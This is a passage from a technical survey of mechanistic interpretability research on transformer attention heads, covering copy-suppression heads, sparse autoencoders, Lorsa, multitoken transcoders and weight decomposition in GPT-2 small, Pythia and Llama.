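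To see which heads influenced the choice, they projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and took the difference

$$\Delta_h = \text{logit}_h(\text{false}) - \text{logit}_h(\text{true})$$

L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 had large positive values, so they pushed the model towards the false answer. Lv and colleagues described L10H0 as helping the model find the right capital. Both findings can hold if L10H0 copies or amplifies a word from the prompt, because that word helps the model find the capital but hurts it in this task.

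L10H7 and L11H10 had the largest negative values and together accounted for about 70% of all the negative contributions in the network. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both, the share of cases in which the true answer won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

In each of the two heads, they then multiplied the attention weight from the final position to the false answer by 5. The true answer then won in 50% of cases, up from 4%. The researchers called this remarkable because they had changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values.

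The fraction makes the intervention sound gentler than it is. The total counts every allowed pair of positions in all 144 heads for a prompt of 21 tokens, and most of those weights have little to do with the choice between Google and Apple. The researchers also changed the weights after the softmax, so a weight of 0.4 would become 2, which the head could never produce by itself. At normal strength, L10H7 lowers the false answer's logit by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05. If all of this comes from reading the false answer, multiplying by 5 lowers the logit by a further

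$$4 \times (1.13 + 1.05) \approx 8.7$$

before any normalisation or reaction in later layers. A drop of 8.7 makes the false answer about 6,000 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same.

### Three descriptions of the same effect

$\Delta_h$ cannot show whether a head promotes the fact or suppresses the false answer, because a head that adds 1 to the logit of "Apple" and a head that subtracts 1 from the logit of "Google" both score −1. Ortu and colleagues looked at the two logits separately and found that L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the logit of "Google" and did not raise the logit of "Apple". Both heads attended mainly to the false answer.

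The structure of a head makes this plausible. A head that reads the position of "Google" can lower "Google" using only the word already there, but to raise "Apple", the vector at that position would also have to contain the iPhone's real developer.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already described L10H7 more generally in *Copy Suppression*. According to them, the head lowers the logit of a word if the word appears earlier in the text and the model is already about to predict it. In an idealised form, with $c$ as a positive constant, the score for attending to position $j$ and the head's output would be

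$$s_{\text{end},\,j} \propto x_{\text{end}}\cdot u_{t_j}, \qquad h_{\text{end}} \approx -c\sum_j A_{\text{end},\,j}\,u_{t_j}$$

The QK circuit compares the current prediction with each earlier word, and the OV circuit writes the negative of whichever word matches. Neither step depends on whether the word is factually correct. McDougall and colleagues reported that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, because removing the head that copied a word leaves L10H7 with nothing to suppress.

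There are thus three possible descriptions of the head. It might promote facts, suppress false statements or suppress copies of any kind. All three predict that strengthening it will help the true answer on the iPhone prompt. They make different predictions about other prompts:

| What the prompt contains | If the head promotes facts | If it suppresses false statements | If it suppresses copies |
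|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer | The true answer gains | The false answer loses | The false answer loses |
| The true answer | The true answer gains | Little changes | The true answer loses |
| No answer, but a word the model is about to repeat | The true answer gains | Little changes | The repeated word loses |

Suppressing copied words can both help and harm, as some invented logits show. Suppose the prompt wrongly names Google, and "Google" has a logit of 14 while the correct answer, "Apple", has 12. If the strengthened head subtracts 3 from the copied word's logit, "Google" falls to 11 and the model answers "Apple", whose logit is unchanged. Now suppose the prompt correctly names Apple, so that "Apple" has a logit of 15 and the runner-up, "the", has 11. Subtracting 3 leaves "Apple" ahead, but subtracting 6 makes the model answer "the".

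The third row of the table covers the capital-city prompts. On these prompts, the model is about to repeat the country's name around layer 9. Lv and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 mainly made that name less likely. Replacing the two heads' outputs with averages made the country's name lose less probability in layer 10 and raised the capital's probability only slightly. This fits copy suppression, since the prompts contain no false statement to suppress and the heads did not make the capital more likely.

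### Strengthening the heads when the prompt is true

In 2025, three teams published reproductions of Ortu and colleagues' work. The reproductions are not fully independent of one another, because they share a co-author, Maria Heuss, and all started from the original experiments. All three confirmed that a few late heads strongly affect the choice between the true and the false answer.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, counted the true answers at different strengths:

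| Multiplier for L10H7 and L11H10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

At very high strengths, the model mostly produced words that were neither of the two answers. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers, with multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. The effect therefore depends on which heads are strengthened and is not a side effect of distorting attention.

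They then replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". This tests the second row of the table. The share of true answers fell steadily as they strengthened the heads. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of 5 and less than 70% with a multiplier of 10. In Pythia-6.9B, where they strengthened three corresponding heads, the share also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and the model mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. Strengthening the supposed fact heads can therefore suppress correct facts, as copy suppression predicts.

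Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead describe the heads as "copy regulators" that suppress the copying of false information and promote the copying of true information. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, because a head's normal contribution can differ from its effect at five or ten times its strength. But strengthening heads that promote true copies should not reduce true answers, and Campregher and colleagues saw true answers decline even at multipliers of 5 and below. Their experiment is the more direct test, and it supports general copy suppression.

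Wiegman and colleagues also found that strengthening several of these heads together had a synergistic effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that the heads share a unit in superposition, because heads whose effects simply add can produce the same result. Suppose the model scores "Google" 5 points above "Apple", and strengthening either of two heads lowers the score for "Google" by 3. Strengthening one head leaves "Google" ahead by 2, but strengthening both puts "Apple" ahead by 1.

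### Where the true answer came from

If the heads only lower the false answer, something else has to supply the true one. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts already contained the true answer inside the subject's name. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007".

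On such a prompt, the intervention strengthens attention to the false maker but not to "Honda". This makes the model less likely to copy the false maker, but it can still copy "Honda". With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of cases when the subject contained that answer, but in only 23% when it did not. In the second group, 45% of the predictions were neither the true nor the false answer. Much of the rise to 50% may therefore come from copying from the product's name rather than recalling a fact.

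The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B. On prompts that did not contain the answer, strengthening its heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model recalls more facts.

Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only prompts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true answer was the model's top prediction on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues then built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts, on which the same intervention raised the true answer's share from 4.98% to 46.15%. The faulty filter therefore does not fully explain the original result.

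They also changed the wording. With "Review:" in place of "Redefine:", the intervention raised the true answer's share from 1.90% to only 30.83%, whereas with "Validate:" it raised the share from 6.28% to 50.16%. Turning the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?") had a larger effect than changing the opening word to any of the alternatives. The true answer's share was 49.8% without any intervention, probably because the model no longer had an identical sentence to complete.

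Strengthening the heads on these questions raised the share to 94%, which looks like a triumph for factual recall. But the percentage leaves out predictions that were neither answer:

| Predictions on 4,329 questions | True answer | False answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal heads | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Strengthened heads | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The false answer lost 1,996 cases, of which only 593 went to the true answer and 1,403 went to other words. If the heads promoted facts, the true answer should have gained far more.

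### Dependence on subject matter

More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, where a product's name often includes its maker's name. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 separately for each subject area, the model began to give the true answer more often than the false one in those two areas and in internet and telecommunications. In all other areas, it still mostly gave the false answer. The effect was weaker still on a second dataset, in which arts, sports and law were more common, although only 228 of its prompts were usable.

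The researchers suggest that different subjects activate different heads, but leaked answers could produce the same pattern even if the active heads didn't change. Campregher and colleagues compared categories more closely, using sets of 124 prompts, and found that a head's contribution depended much more on the type of answer than on the type of subject. In GPT-2 small, the main heads' effects varied in strength but not in direction.

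In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the true answer on some prompts and the false answer on others. For example, L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its $\Delta_h$ averaged only 0.03 over the full dataset, but its value on individual prompts typically differed from that average by about 0.78. Ranking heads by average effect would therefore have missed it. The head is relevant to the superposition hypothesis because it seems to have different effects in different contexts, but nobody has shown that it shares either effect with other heads.

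Dotsinski and colleagues also looked for such heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. They found one head that clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Switching off the false-answer head, or multiplying the relevant attention in the two strongest true-answer heads by 5, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. This weak effect is somewhat surprising because Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, which *Architecture, Not Scale* linked to circuits concentrated in one or two heads. The logit lens may have failed to find the important heads in this model, or the computation may be less concentrated there.

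### A memory head that wrote geography

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had run a similar contest in Pythia-1.4b. One prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. They paired 248 capitals with one another to make 62,992 prompts. They used the difference between the two cities' logits to identify L15H7 as a "memory head" that favoured the city the model had learned in training.

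They multiplied this head's value vectors by a constant. A multiplier of −0.7 worked best for making the model follow the prompt. It raised the share of answers containing the city in the prompt from 26% to 86% and lowered the share containing the memorised capital from 43% to 4%. Because the multiplier is negative, it reverses the head's output rather than just removing it. If the head normally favours "Warsaw" over "London" by 3, the reversed head favours "London" by 2.1, a swing of 5.1.

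It was much harder to push the model toward memorised answers. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough, since MLP layers also store facts.

The head clearly matters for capitals, but "memory head" is too broad a name. When the researchers broke its OV matrix into its main output directions, many of the associated words were geographical. They then applied the same multiplier to CounterFact prompts about other kinds of facts. The model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither. If the head controlled memory in general, the multiplier should have made the model follow the prompt for these facts too.

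Scaling a second memory head gave similar results, but its output words were much harder to interpret. So two heads can have nearly the same effect in an intervention even if they look quite different internally.

The memory head they found in GPT-2 XL was L35H19. If they number layers and heads from zero, as researchers usually do, it is also one of the knowledge hubs that Geva and colleagues found. Two methods seem to have identified the same head, and both sets of results suggest that it handles places and peoples.

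### From a large effect to a correct label

In each of these studies, researchers used an intervention to show that a head mattered for a task, then named the head after its apparent role in that task. The interventions are much stronger evidence that the head matters than that its name is accurate. Multiplying L10H7's attention by 5 changes thousands of answers whether the head promotes facts or suppresses copies, so the size of the change doesn't show which it does. Results on prompts with true statements can show this, because the two descriptions predict opposite effects there.

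Copy suppression explains L11H10's effects on three different tasks. In each, the head suppresses a word that is already in the prompt and that the model is about to predict. This appears to support the truth on the iPhone prompt, but it suppresses the country's name on capital-city prompts and works against the correct name in the name-completion task. Labeling the head by its effect on each task could also make it look polysemantic, as if it had three unrelated functions.

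The number of attention units in GPT-2 small therefore depends on how well researchers describe them, as it did in the toy models with skip-trigrams. L10H7 and L11H10 look more like two heads doing the same job than two heads sharing several jobs. But McDougall and colleagues' account leaves almost a quarter of L10H7's effect unexplained, and researchers cannot tell whether that remainder belongs to other units by strengthening or removing the whole head.

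## Learned attention features that span several heads

Removing or strengthening a whole head changes everything it does. To look for units smaller than a head or spread across several, researchers train a second network, in which only a few parts are active at a time, to imitate an attention layer. They then check which heads each part relies on. Parts that rely on several heads could be examples of the superposition that the toy models suggested. But this training favours a compact description, so it may combine heads into one part even when each could do the job alone. Of the three main attempts, only the earliest used GPT-2.

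### Features of a whole layer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of GPT-2 small. Each head computes an attention-weighted average of 64-dimensional value vectors, then maps the result into the residual stream. The researchers joined a layer's 12 averages into one 768-dimensional vector $z$. The autoencoder approximates $z$ as a sum of features, where each feature $a$ has a direction $d_a$ of length one. Most of the autoencoders had 24,576 features. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the feature strengths, so on average only 3 to 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer.

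Because $z$ keeps the heads side by side, each direction $d_a$ consists of 12 slices, one per head. The relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature head $k$ writes:

$$\text{share}_{a,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{a,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{a,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, those two heads' shares are 57% and 43%. Training a separate autoencoder for each head would have ruled out features that span several heads.

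When the researchers replaced a layer's real output with the reconstruction, the model kept 76–99% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. A score of 0% would mean the model predicted no better than with the output set to zero. They also judged 30 random features per layer and found a clear explanation for 80% of them on average. The samples were small, so the true rate in layer 8, which had the lowest figure at 60%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

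The reconstructions were less reliable in the layers that contain the heads known to affect factual answers. On the name-completion task, the reconstructions for layers 1–6 roughly preserved the model's preference for the correct name, but those for layer 0 and layers 7–11 had noticeable errors. L9H8, L10H0, L10H7 and L11H10 are all in layers 7–11. The researchers suspect that their autoencoders for the late layers lack features for the heads that suppress copied words.

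### A survey of 144 heads

For every head in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues picked the ten features with the highest share for that head, and one of them judged whether the ten were related:

| The ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All but one or two related | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

They concluded that about 90% of the heads have at least two unrelated jobs. Counting the heads in the second row as having one job would lower this to 85%.

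They checked one case by intervention. The features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating L10H2 hurt performance most on both tasks, so the head seems to do both. The other labels are based mostly on reading features, although several match earlier findings about particular heads.

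*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) provided earlier evidence, without relying on these autoencoders, that some heads perform several tasks. It identified heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and reported that these heads also perform other tasks.

The 90% figure also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of L5H10 track the topic of a text and promote words that fit it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some topics are unrelated, but "promote words that fit the context" could count as a single job. Similarly, *Copy Suppression* describes L10H7 as having one main role across all the model's training text, yet an autoencoder could represent that role with a separate feature for each word the head suppresses.

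Finding more features than heads is not enough to show that a model has more attention units than heads. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that each drew at least 60% of their weight from one induction head, L1H6. Of these, 450 passed a test for predicting the continuation of repeated text. One of them predicts only "board", and others predict other words, but the rule "predict the word that came next last time" describes them all.

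One way to check whether features serve the same function is to test whether the head processes them similarly. Luger and colleagues did this for the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same transformation. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content and were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The head thus seems to apply one operation to content that the rest of the model represents separately. GPT-2's L5H10 is a natural candidate for the same check.

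Features can also show that heads that look redundant do different things. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. The top features of L5H1 mostly respond when at least two tokens in a row have been repeated, whereas L5H5 needs only one repeated token. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this on real text by changing one of the repeated tokens so that only a single token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

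Kissane and colleagues warn, however, that the survey cannot detect a head's part in attention head superposition, because they deliberately looked at features that rely mostly on one head. If three heads wrote a feature equally, each would have only a third of it, and the feature could easily miss the top ten for all three. The survey can therefore show that a head has several jobs, but it would tend to miss those the head shares with other heads.

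### A feature written by three heads

The same autoencoders can find features shared by several heads when researchers search for them directly. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues describe one that activates inside questions beginning with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads in the second layer each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the feature's strength. For the "board" feature, L1H6 alone accounted for 94%.

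The researchers see this as a sign that autoencoders could help with attention head superposition. But the penalty on feature strengths would produce a shared feature even if each head worked independently. Suppose two heads both react to "Which", and each writes a signal of strength 1 in its own slice, so that together they write $(1, 1)$. Two separate features would need strengths that add up to 2. One shared feature along the diagonal needs only

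$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

so training prefers the shared feature. It merges the heads because they are active together, whether or not either could do the job alone.

Jermyn and colleagues also point out that each head's contribution to an autoencoder's feature varies from prompt to prompt, so a feature that looks shared on average could come from one head in some texts and a different head in others. A researcher could test this for the three "Which" heads by removing them one at a time and then together. The evidence that they share the feature comes from adding up their contributions, not from removing them.

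### Rebuilding the layer with thousands of heads

An autoencoder receives the layer's output and reproduces it, so it doesn't have to learn where the heads attend. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead trained a replacement for the attention layer. It receives the layer's input, computes its own attention patterns and has to predict the output. They call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. (Jermyn and colleagues also tried a replacement layer with many heads, but ran into training problems that they could not resolve.)

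Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ from the residual stream and writes one direction $w_o$. At position $i$, its activation is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and it writes $z_i w_o$. The layer keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at each position and adds up what they write. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the output of the original layer. There is no separate sparsity penalty, because the limit of $K$ already forces most heads to be inactive.

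He and colleagues trained Lorsa on two models, neither of them GPT-2:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Pythia-160M is the closer comparison, because it has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, just like GPT-2 small.

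In Pythia, the replacement layer has about 500 times as many heads as the original but, as the row for QK circuits shows, only eight times as many attention patterns. Each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares a QK circuit, so its heads attend to the same positions with the same weights. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an original head in which only some output directions are active at a time. They still describe the 64 as individual heads because their functions are often related but distinct, and sometimes have no clear relation.

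Many of the learned heads resemble ones that researchers had already found by hand, including induction, successor and copy-suppression heads. One head in Pythia responds to Apple and its products, such as the iPhone. The factual prompts test this kind of association, but the head's label comes from an automated description, not a test of recall. On automated scores of how well such descriptions predict behaviour, Lorsa heads beat autoencoder features in six comparisons, lost in three and tied in 15.

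The clearest example of heads sharing a task comes from arithmetic in Llama. Given "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. He and colleagues used path patching to find heads for specific tasks, which gave them causal evidence that the selected heads mattered. The example shows how several heads can jointly identify one number, which is composition, but it doesn't show how one head can do several jobs.

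### Matching new units to original heads

To test whether the learned units are spread over the original heads, He and colleagues expressed each Lorsa head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs. The original heads' outputs are generally not orthogonal, so measuring each overlap separately would count some of the Lorsa head's output twice.

In an invented example, let two original heads write $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the Lorsa head write $u = (0.8, 0.4)$. The overlap of $u$ with each original head is 0.8, which adds up to 1.6. But there is only one way to build $u$ from the two:

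$$(0.8,\ 0.4) = 0.5\,(1,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

This method, called oblique projection, assigns half of the unit to each head. The researchers averaged the fractions over more than a million tokens, then counted how many original heads they needed to account for over 90% of each unit.

In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from a single original head. About a quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. The main text, however, gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%. That figure may count only the units that need at least three heads, but the paper does not explain the difference.

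The count also depends on the 90% threshold. A unit that draws 88% of its output from one head and 12% from another counts as spread over two. The fractions become less stable when the original heads write in similar directions. If $b$ were $(0.98, 0.2)$, the output $(0.99, 0.1)$ would split evenly between the two heads, but $(0.99, 0.02)$ would split roughly 90 to 10. A small error in what Lorsa learns could therefore change which heads a unit is attributed to.

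Even an accurate count would include redundancy. One Lorsa head predicts "you" in repeated text and is split almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7, two original heads that both perform induction. He and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each original head contributes to induction in general, and L5H0 scored 4.00 while L5H7 scored 0.62. Both heads seem able to continue repeated text, so Lorsa may have merged two versions of the same operation. Lorsa allows only 64 active heads per token, so using one for both versions leaves room for another head.

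In another experiment, they trained a version of Lorsa that had to use the original heads' QK circuits, so no unit could attend differently from an original head. This version left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.2% for a version that started from the same circuits but could change them. They take this as evidence that Lorsa's QK circuits learn something the original ones do not contain. But the difference is small, which suggests that the original attention patterns are adequate for most of the output. If many units depended on a mixture of patterns, the difference would probably be larger, unless the 64 active heads gave Lorsa enough spare capacity to compensate.

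The remaining 11% or so matters because the parts that are hardest to learn may include the most widely shared units. Lorsa keeps only the strongest heads, so it can easily lose a computation made up of many weak contributions. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and autoencoders tend to make larger errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so they may both be missing something. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, which may help explain why so many learned parts go unused. It also cautions that methods such as autoencoders and Lorsa do not directly test the superposition hypothesis, even when they work well in practice.

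### One feature with a weight for every head

Multitoken transcoders make sharing between heads an explicit part of each feature. Jermyn and colleagues trained them with 100,000 features on an unnamed 18-layer transformer, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Each feature has three parts. An encoder reads its strength $f_a(j)$ from the residual stream at each source position. A head loading vector $m_a$ then combines the original heads' attention patterns to move that strength to other positions:

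$$g_a(i) = \sum_j \Big(m_{a,0}\, I_{ij} + \sum_h m_{a,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, f_a(j)$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise, which allows a feature to stay at the same position. Finally, a decoder multiplies $g_a(i)$ by the direction the feature writes.

Suppose a feature for basketball players has strength 2 at "Jordan", and its loadings are 0.5 for Head 1 and 1 for Head 2. If the two heads attend from the end of the prompt to "Jordan" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the strength that arrives is

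$$2 \times (0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.2) = 1$$

Unlike an autoencoder's feature, this one uses the heads in the same proportions on every prompt.

The researchers tested for superposition by training a second version in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between seemingly unrelated words. The researchers called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

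This is more informative than counting heads after training, because it measures how much is lost by limiting each feature to one head. Heads that do similar work on different occasions would explain such a loss. For example, of GPT-2's L5H1 and L5H5, one continues long repeats and the other also continues short ones. A feature for "board is next" could combine their patterns, while a one-head version might need two features, even though each head would still have a job that made sense by itself. Heads with identical patterns would not explain the loss, since a feature could use one of them and its decoder could write a stronger output.

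Composition could also produce features that span several heads. A common type of feature adds information from the current token and subtracts information from the previous one. If a different head attends to each position, a single shared feature can describe the difference, but so can two one-head features. The mixed attention patterns can have negative weights, as in the toy model with five features and two heads. No real head could produce such weights, so some of the shared features may be convenient summaries that match no separate operation in the model.

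The result also seems at odds with the small loss in the Lorsa experiment, where each unit had to use an original QK circuit, but the two experiments measure different things. The Lorsa experiment compares errors at the same number of active units, while this one compares numbers of active features at the same error. If adding features reduces the error only slowly, a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features. The models and training methods also differ. Neither comparison intervenes on the original heads to test whether a function fails without their combination.

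The transcoders also don't give a natural count of the units in a layer. Many features had almost the same head loadings, including groups involved in induction, in predicting punctuation and in reading code. Since each feature can carry only one direction, a group might be a single operation that copies many kinds of information. Group sizes followed a smooth distribution, although the researchers had expected many small groups for simple skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

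### Units in more than one layer

A unit could also span several layers, and methods that study one layer at a time would then split it up. To look for such units, Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which contain the information that heads can copy from each position. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads, and trained one autoencoder on each layer and one on both together.

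At the same normalised error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers called this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers, and became more confident that attention superposition exists across layers as well as heads.

The joint autoencoder may use fewer active features for a simpler reason. A value vector depends only on what the residual stream contains at one position, not on whether any head attends there. If the residual stream at "Jordan" contains "basketball player" in both layer 4 and layer 10, the values in both layers can contain it too. Separate autoencoders for the two layers would each need a feature for it, while the joint one would need only one. That alone would halve the number of active features, even if the heads in the two layers never contributed to the same operation.

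Evidence from the heads' outputs would be more relevant. Jermyn and colleagues also trained features that could span several layers of attention outputs, together with features for the MLP layers. This somewhat improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, which they took as some further evidence for units that cross layers. But heads that duplicate each other's work would produce this improvement too. If heads in several layers can all write the sport, as in Anthropic's Michael Jordan experiment, a single feature could summarise their output even if any one of them were enough to produce the answer.

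## Decomposing weights into parts that span heads

Autoencoders, Lorsa and transcoders all use a new network to imitate an attention layer, so the units researchers find with them may belong to that network and not to the model. The alternative is to divide up the model's own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Oliver Clive-Griffin and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, do this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, and a part can span more than one head.

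### A matrix as a sum of parts

A layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one matrix, stacked on top of each other. Suppose a layer has two heads with one dimension each, and the residual stream has two dimensions. The query matrix might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

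The top row computes Head 1's query and the bottom row computes Head 2's. Each part on the right is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. The first part reads the first coordinate and writes to both heads, while the second reads the second coordinate and writes only to Head 2. The input (1, 0) uses only the first part, although it affects the queries of both heads. If the matrix were split by head instead, this input would use both pieces.

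In general, VPD writes a matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads and $u_c$ the direction it writes. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method could in principle represent operations in superposition. But any matrix has endlessly many such sums, and most of them would reveal nothing about how the model works.

### Four aims

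To choose among these sums, Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts towards four aims:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs few of them on any one input.
3. Any set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the same output.
4. Each part is simple.

For the first aim, they keep what the parts fail to capture as a leftover matrix and penalise its size. For the second, they train another network to assign each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token, and penalise the total importance. Based on its published dimensions, this network has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they decompose.

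The third aim is where ablation comes in. During training, the researchers multiply each part by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and the model's predictions should hardly change. Training penalises any change, so a part can earn a low importance only if the model tolerates its partial or complete removal.

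The test has to remove different subsets of the unneeded parts, not just all of them together. Otherwise, a decomposition could pass by having a separate part for every text in the training data, each producing the right output on that text alone, plus one more part to make the total match the original weights. Keeping only the part for the current text would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the parts would amount to a lookup table. Switching some of the other parts back on would ruin the output and reveal this. Similarly, two parts that cancel each other count as important if removing both preserves the output but removing only one does not.

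A rank-one part is fairly simple, but the researchers found that it could still serve two unrelated purposes. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a part is needed. If a part has an importance of 1 at 500 positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $500 \log_2 501 \approx 4{,}484$. For two parts needed at 250 positions each, the total is proportional to $2 \times 250 \log_2 251 \approx 3{,}986$, so training favours splitting the part by purpose.

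### Random and adversarial ablation

VPD's predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), drew the masks at random. VPD also trains against an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the permitted masks with the largest effect on the output.

Suppose 100 parts are judged unneeded, but half of them raise the logit of " Italy" by 0.1 each and the other half lower it by 0.1 each. Removing them all changes nothing, and giving each a random strength typically shifts the logit by about 0.3. An adversary can shift it by 5 by keeping all the parts that raise it and removing all the parts that lower it. Random tests rarely try anything close to this combination, so they can make a decomposition look much more reliable than it is. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an adversarial test could make the predictions worse than random guesses.

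The adversary can also be too strict. If a model stores many circuits in superposition, each inactive one adds a little noise, which normally averages out. The 100 small effects in the example could be noise of this kind, and calling all 100 parts important would then be misleading. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same masks on every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text. They do not know how robust a decomposition should be.

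### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

To put the approximation error in perspective, they compared the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original model's training:

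| Parts in use | Prediction loss | Share of original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Adversarial masks do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. If the paper measures KL divergence in nats, as is usual, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8, so the masks found after 320 steps had made the model confidently wrong.

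When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts than transcoders, which are networks trained to approximate an MLP layer with a few active features. This held for all three ways of counting active parts. But the researchers had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each layer. The advantage disappeared when the training goals matched, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. The comparison left out attention, so it does not show that VPD describes heads better than Lorsa or multitoken transcoders do.

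A more relevant result for counting units is that VPD used a similar number of parts regardless of how many it was allowed. When the allowance ranged from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500–7,000 by a stricter count. The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the allowance, because broad features split into narrower ones.

### Parts that cross heads

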